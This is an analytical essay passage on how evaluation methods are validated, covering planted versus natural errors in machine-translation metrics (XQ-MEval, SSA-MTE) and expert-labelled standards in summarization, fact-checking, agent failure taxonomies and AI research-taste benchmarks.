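SSA-MTE contains natural errors rather than planted ones, so it has the usual weaknesses of human annotation. In *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge*, Li, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared metrics with adequacy scores from people who had first marked the errors. The average Spearman correlation with these scores was 0.506 for chrF and 0.467 for MetricX-25. Averaged over the metrics, the correlation was 0.491 for Portuguese–Nyanja but 0.147 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa.

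Only one person scored each translation, so a low correlation could mean that the metrics work poorly for Emakhuwa or that the human scores are noisy. Planted errors could help to separate these explanations. If a metric can't tell a good Emakhuwa translation from one with half its content missing, noise in the human scores can't explain that failure.

Li and colleagues also show that suitable training data helps. A metric built for African languages reached 0.552, and a version trained on further examples from the same dataset as the test reached 0.630. Some of that gain could come from learning the annotators' habits.

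### Planting the same number of errors in nine languages

Companies often average a metric's scores over several languages to get one figure for a system. This assumes that equally bad translations get the same score in every language. Natural errors are a poor test of this, because the annotators for German may be stricter than those for Spanish. *XQ-MEval* (2026) uses planted errors instead.

One test set starts from 102 English sentences with professional-quality translations into Chinese, Japanese, Lao, Vietnamese, Indonesian, French, Spanish, Sinhala and German. GPT-4o inserted one error at a time, of four MQM types: something added, omitted, mistranslated or left in English. It did this separately in the first and second half of each sentence, so every translation had up to eight damaged versions.

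Native speakers then rejected versions in which the marked passage was not a real error or the rest of the sentence had changed. For six languages, two reviewers had to accept each version, but only one reviewer was available for Lao, Vietnamese and Sinhala. The reviewers agreed on 96% to 98% of cases. High agreement was likely even by chance, because they accepted nearly every version. Two people who each rejected 4% of the versions at random would agree 92% of the time.

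Each translation combines up to five errors that do not overlap. Each error carries a penalty of 5 points, the same as a major error under MQM, so a translation with three errors has a penalty of 15 in any language.

The metrics' scores for the same penalty differed between languages, and the differences usually grew with the number of errors. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the nine languages' average scores divided by their mean) ranged from 2.4% to 3.8% for COMETKiwi-22, from 2.5% to 7.6% for COMET-22, and from 23% to 24% for MetricX-23.

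However, this measure depends on where zero falls on a metric's scale. If three languages get 80, 82 and 84 out of 100, the coefficient is 2.4%, but if the same judgments are expressed as penalties of 20, 18 and 16, it rises to 11%. MetricX produces penalties, so part of its apparent inconsistency may come from its scale.

A constant difference in scores between languages doesn't change the ranking of systems that all translate the same languages, but a difference in the points deducted per error can. Suppose a metric deducts 10 points for a German error and 4 for a Lao one. System A makes one error per German sentence and three per Lao sentence, while system B makes two per German sentence and one per Lao sentence. B makes fewer errors, but averaged over the two languages, the metric deducts 12 points per sentence from B and 11 from A.

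*XQ-MEval* proposes correcting each score by subtracting the metric's average for that language and dividing by its standard deviation for that language. In the example, German scores would be more spread out than Lao ones, so dividing by the standard deviation would make the drop in score per error more similar between the two languages. *XQ-MEval* tested this on artificial systems assembled from the damaged translations. With all nine languages, the Kendall correlation between seven metrics' average scores and the penalties for the planted errors rose from 0.83–0.90 to 0.86–0.93.

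These gains are small, and the averages and standard deviations came from the same collection of planted errors as the test. On real English–German and English–Spanish translations with MQM annotations, the correction raised COMETKiwi-23's correlation only from 0.45 to 0.47. A company comparing systems across languages would probably do better to look at each language separately before averaging.

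### Where planted and natural errors disagree

A metric can do well on natural errors and badly on a challenge set, or the reverse. The table compares results from the 2025 contest. The first column of figures is accuracy on single segments with WMT's expert annotations, and the second is the Spearman correlation on SSA-MTE. A dash means the metric did not take part or has no published average.

| Metric | WMT segments | African languages | Times it preferred English to mixed text (of 18) | Gender gap |
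|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.506 | 0 | – |
| rankedCOMET | 0.539 | 0.364 | 0 | over 70% |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.467 | 16 | – |
| Polycand-2 | 0.506 | 0.132 | 1 | under 4% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.484 | 0.244 | 17 | – |
| mr7.2.1 | 0.467 | 0.380 | 0 | – |
| UvA-MT | 0.464 | – | 17 | over 100% |

RankedCOMET was among the best of the trained metrics on WMT's segments but had one of the largest gender gaps. Few differences between ordinary translations depend on the gender of a nurse or an engineer, so a metric can have a strong gender bias without losing much agreement with experts. MetricX-25 also did fairly well on natural errors but preferred English text to partly Chinese text.

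By contrast, mr7.2.1 handled translations in the wrong language perfectly but came near the bottom on WMT's segments. The measure of agreement may partly explain the low placing, since it penalizes metrics that give round numbers, and mr7.2.1 ranked whole systems better than MetricX-25 did (0.760 against 0.711).

Polycand-2 had a small gender gap, but its scores for African languages hardly agreed with people's judgments. A metric that gave every translation a score of 50 would have no gender gap, so a test for differences that should not affect a metric's scores is useful only alongside a test for differences that should.

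The results differ most for COMETKiwi-22. In *XQ-MEval*, its average scores tied for the best correlation with the planted penalties, at 0.90. On WMT's real systems in 2025, its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.526, close to chance. The measures and languages differ, but the main reason is probably that the artificial systems were easier to tell apart. They differed by whole major errors, and *XQ-MEval* warns that such large gaps inflate the correlation. Real systems often differ by an occasional slightly awkward phrase or subtle mistranslation.

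Knowles and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 or the other language models that led WMT's 2025 ranking of systems as metrics, so their results can't show whether those models share the same weaknesses.

### What planted errors leave uncertain

Planted errors can be odd, or easier to detect than natural ones. The reviewers for *XQ-MEval* said that combined errors could look unnatural, though each was still an error. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar mismatch between artificial and real data when training metrics.

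Planting errors in the reference translation also gives some metrics an unrealistic advantage. If a researcher changes one word of a reference and then uses chrF to compare the result with the original, everything but that word matches. A real translation would differ from the reference in many harmless ways, and chrF would have to distinguish those differences from the error.

Planting an error establishes which version of a translation is worse, but not how much worse. In one German example from *XQ-MEval*, GPT-4o added that bacteria from a United Nations camp had also reached "other waters". In a Japanese one, it changed the camp's waste to its food supply. Each counts as a major error and lowers the score by 5 points, but an MQM annotator might well call the first one minor. This matters when comparing languages, because GPT-4o did not insert the same errors in each. If it happened to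 choose milder errors in Lao than in German, a perfect metric would give the Lao translations higher scores and appear biased. A cleaner test would plant the same error in every language, such as replacing one number with another.

The original translations may also contain errors. Suppose the Lao translations were slightly worse than the German ones before anyone planted errors in them. A metric that uses the source would correctly give the Lao translations lower scores, but *XQ-MEval* would count the difference as bias. A metric that only compares texts with the reference would not detect the difference, because the same mistakes appear in both. Before planting errors, researchers could have experts annotate a sample of the originals in each language and remove the sentences in which they find mistakes.

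## Expert-labelled standards outside translation

Researchers in other fields have also judged cheap evaluation methods against expert labels, often where errors are harder to define than in translation. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of automatic news summaries from experts and crowd workers. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google, 2024) tested SAFE, a program that checks the facts in a long answer. Cemri and Pan (2025) built MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer.

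The table gives the main results. Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

| Case | Who set the standard | Agreement among them | Cheaper method | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 3 people who had written about summarization | Alpha 0.41, then 0.71 after a second round | Crowd ratings | Correlation near 0 |
| SAFE | The researchers, on 100 disputed facts | – | Language model with a search engine | Right on 76 of the 100 |
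| MAST | 6 experts | Kappa 0.88 | OpenAI's o1 model | Kappa 0.77 |
| TASTE | 10 AI safety researchers | About 77% of pairs | Language models | At most 60% of pairs |

### When experts and crowds rate different things

Fabbri and colleagues collected 16 models' summaries of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports every claim), fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had published conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

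In the first round, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated, which random errors can't explain, so the groups must have been rating different things. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.68 and the average of five crowd workers 0.83. Two groups measuring the same thing would then have a correlation of about √(0.68 × 0.83), or 0.75.

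The crowd workers gave similar scores for all four qualities, perhaps because their overall impression of a summary influenced each score. One summary was factually correct but repeated words and phrases. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. *HaRiM+* (2022) replotted the two sets of scores, also found them unrelated, and prefers the expert scores because the experts agreed more closely after a second round. Examples like this summary are a better reason to trust the experts, since anyone can see the repeated words.

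The experts' scores also exposed weaknesses in automatic metrics. chrF had the highest system-level Kendall correlation for coherence, at 0.40. With 17 systems, a metric that ranked them at random would have a correlation above 0.35 or below -0.35 about one time in 20. Fabbri and colleagues compared two dozen metrics and variants, so one correlation that large could easily be luck.

For consistency, the best metric reached 0.71, but a simple count of how much text the summary copied in long stretches reached 0.65, higher than all but two of the metrics. A summary that copies the article can't invent much, so for these systems one could predict the experts' ranking fairly well without checking any facts. The test would be harder with newer systems that paraphrase more.

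Summarization researchers still disagree about whom to hire to judge summaries. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that most recent efforts rely on crowd workers, and cites a 2022 review in which only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described their quality control.

### Agreement reached by discussion

The three experts in *SummEval* raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71 by rechecking scores that differed by more than 2 points. If two of the experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked. Otherwise all three did. They could see each other's scores and discuss them.

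This procedure corrects misreadings, but it also puts pressure on an expert who noticed something the others missed. Suppose two experts give a summary 5 for consistency and the third gives it 2 after finding an invented date. Only the third has to reconsider. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical. The agreement of 0.71 was still measured after the experts had seen each other's answers, so the first-round figure is a better guide to how closely a new expert would agree with any one of them.

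For MAST, experts read traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. They reached a kappa of 0.88 after three rounds of discussion on 15 traces. They changed the failure definitions as well as their own labels, as the designers of any new scheme must. Cemri and Pan report human agreement of 0.79 on new agent systems, which is better evidence of whether other people could use the finished list.

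Experts do not always agree so well about agents. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled agents' attempts to solve puzzles together and reached a kappa of only 0.398 on whether the agents had properly grounded the information they shared. The tasks and labels differ from MAST's, so both results can be right, but a team with its own list of failures can't assume its experts will match MAST's 0.88.

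Baig and colleagues used a better design to find out what discussion achieves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed it in two separate pairs and revised their scores. The team could therefore compare a researcher's preference with those of two people who had not taken part in the same conversation:

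| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion, where a coin toss would give 50%, to 68% for the confident ones afterwards. But agreement across all judgments fell slightly after discussion, so most of the improvement depends on keeping only the confident ones. The 68% is also based on only 65 comparisons.

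The recorded discussions help explain why talking did so little. In 32% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or because both found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing could fix most of that. In another 44%, they disagreed because they had different expectations about how well a technique would work, or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. When Riley and colleagues had translators revise each other's marks, most disagreement came from errors that some translators had overlooked but accepted once they saw them. Researchers who disagree about which problems matter, by contrast, may still disagree after reading carefully.

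### Sending only the disagreements to experts

Expert time is expensive, and one way to use less of it is to run two cheaper methods and ask experts only about the cases where they differ. Wei, Yang and colleagues did this with SAFE, a program that uses a language model to split an answer into single facts, looks each one up with Google Search, and decides whether the results support it. They ran it on 16,011 facts from biographies written by language models. Crowd workers had already labelled these facts for an earlier study.

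SAFE and the crowd gave the same label to 72% of the facts. The researchers labelled a random sample of 100 of the remaining facts themselves, and agreed with SAFE on 76, with the crowd on 19 and with neither on 5. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd.

These figures can't show how accurate SAFE is, because nobody checked the facts on which it agreed with the crowd. The table applies the sample's results to all the disputed facts and varies the share of agreed labels that are wrong:

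| Agreed labels that are wrong | SAFE's accuracy | Crowd's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| 10% | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| 25% | 75% | 59% | 16 points |

A shared mistake lowers both methods' accuracies equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A reader can therefore tell which method is better without checking the agreed cases, provided the experts judge the disputed ones fairly, but would need to check the agreed cases too to know whether SAFE is accurate enough to use.

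Crowd workers and search engines could plausibly make the same mistakes. If Wikipedia repeats a wrong birth date that is also all over the web, both will confirm it. The facts that both get wrong are also likely to be the ones most worth an expert's time.

The results on the disputed cases are also open to doubt. The crowd workers had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while the researchers used the whole internet, as SAFE does. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, a crowd worker who rejected it was marked wrong despite following the instructions. The researchers had also built the program they were judging. A stricter test would have used outside experts who saw the two labels without knowing which came from SAFE. SAFE led 76 to 19, so it would probably still have won, but perhaps by less.

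The second round in *SummEval* also could not catch errors that every rater had missed, and later work copied this design. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters with experience in summarizing product reviews revisited only ratings that differed by 2 points or more. If all three had overlooked an invented claim about a product, they would not have revisited that rating. In the earlier proofreading example, two people each found about half the errors in a text. An expert who settled only their disagreements would miss the roughly one quarter of errors that neither person had found.

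The researchers could fix this by also sending the experts a random sample of the agreements. If the experts checked 100 agreed facts and found no mistakes, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the agreed labels were wrong. SAFE's accuracy would then be at least about 91%, ignoring the uncertainty in the disputed sample. The experts would have to check 200 of the 16,011 facts instead of 100.

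### When the cheaper method takes over the labelling

Cemri and Pan used their expert labels to validate an automatic annotator, OpenAI's o1 with instructions for applying the list of failures. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that only about 15% of the labels recorded a failure, so an annotator that always answered "no failure" would have been right about 85% of the time. The recall of 0.77 is more informative, since it means that o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had found.

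o1 still came close to the human agreement of 0.79 on new systems, so using it to compare agent systems is reasonable. But its labels have since become a data set in their own right. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* offers labels for 1,242 traces and 14 kinds of failure, over 17,000 labels in all, and o1 assigned them. Anyone who uses them to judge other automatic annotators is measuring agreement with o1, so a program that finds the failures o1 missed will lose credit for them.

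*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses the same list more carefully. It studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and the automatic judge of their failures came from the same model family as that stronger model. The researchers therefore checked 40 traces by hand and agreed with the judge's main label on 35 of them (87.5%). With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. They compare this with MAST's 94%, but choosing the same main label from 14 is harder than agreeing on 14 separate yes-or-no questions when most answers are no, so the lower figure may reflect equally good agreement.

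Other recent work gives reasons to keep checking model judges. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same information and the same definitions of failure, but they disagreed about the details. When one agent system replied that its tools couldn't determine a politician's country, one judge called this an empty answer and another called it a wrong fact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked models to label whole debates between agents. The models sometimes recognized broad types of failure, but did poorly at identifying which turn caused the problem and whether a later reply had repaired it. o1's result therefore applies to MAST's definitions and to traces like those the experts read.

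### What the models fail at in TASTE

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart, limiting how often any proposal could appear. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer, and other researchers agreed with it about 77% of the time. Removing different surplus pairs gives estimates from 70% to 82%.

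When the test appeared in August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others matched between about 41% and 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues therefore judged Fable 5 only narrowly better than chance and could not distinguish the other models from guessing.

The models may judge research badly, but they also seem to apply a different rule from the researchers. Both were instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged by this anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question right, far worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the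 models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

The labels may also contain a good deal of personal taste. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. When the team showed the models examples of the researchers' judgments, the models often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked. This helped some models, but such a gain would not mean they had become better judges of research.

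The way the proposals were chosen could have further disadvantaged the models. Claude wrote 80 proposals for each question and did most of the narrowing down to three. This probably removed the proposals that a language model could easily recognize as weak, leaving differences that models find hard to detect.

The comparison with humans is also not quite equal, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. One author of the *TASTE* post, replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that each researcher had spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion. Experts given more time might agree with the models more often or less often.

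Experiments can provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a fixed coding program ran them, and the model's score depended on the results. Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert attempt with less than half the computing power. It was given the problems, though, whereas the researchers in *TASTE* also judged whether a problem was worth solving. A model that is excellent at solving problems could be poor at making that judgement.

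Another possible standard is how quickly a published paper gathers citations, which *TastyBench* uses because it requires no experts. This standard is cheap and doesn't depend on any small group's taste, but a paper from a famous lab can gather citations quickly without being especially useful.

### What translation has that other fields lack

The main reason to trust expert marks, even when experts overlook many errors, is that another person can check each one. A translator who marks "6 pm" as an error can point to the German source, which gives the time as 4 pm. Summaries and factual claims can be checked in a similar way, since an article either supports a claim or doesn't. In *SummEval*, the experts disagreed less about consistency than about relevance and coherence. An expert standard for consistency is therefore easier to defend than one for relevance, even though the same three people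 produced both.

The trace of an agent failure shows what happened but not always why. If one agent ignores another's correct advice and the program then crashes, annotators can agree that the advice was ignored, but they would have to rerun the agents to find out whether the program would have worked if it had been followed. *Ask Your Advisor* therefore uses MAST's labels to describe failures, not to establish their causes.

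A research proposal has no source text. Its quality depends on what would happen if someone carried it out and how much the result would matter. The researchers' preferences are evidence of that quality, but a model's judgement can differ from them without being wrong.

Translation is also an established profession whose members learn shared conventions before any researcher hires them, which is why Freitag and colleagues could leave so much to the translators' judgment. There is no such profession for reading agent traces, so MAST's experts had to create their conventions as they worked. Another team would need to learn those conventions before its disagreements meant much. AI safety research is a profession of sorts, but a young one, and *TASTE* counted people with six months' experience as experts.

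Translation researchers can test a surprising result on another year's data, because WMT has produced annotations by different teams, under different schemes, for many languages. *TASTE* has 92 pairs and one group of researchers, so nobody yet knows whether a second group would prefer the same proposals.

Expert labelling can still work without all of these advantages. The organizer should first have new experts, who took no part in the discussions, independently label a random sample. If they agree well enough for the decision at hand, the labels can serve as a standard for that decision. If they don't, the organizer should ask them for evidence. If a disagreement disappears once someone points to a line in the article or the trace, the labelling needs more care. If disagreements persist, the organizer should publish the range of opinions and describe any model that matches the majority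 as a predictor of expert opinion.

Carrying out a few research proposals would help more than collecting many more opinions about them. Each proposal in *TASTE* was meant for a four-month programme with two researchers, each with a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month. Carrying out both proposals in ten of the pairs could cost up to $2.4 million in computing alone. Ten pairs would be too few to rank the models, but could show whether the proposals that the researchers confidently preferred lead to better research.
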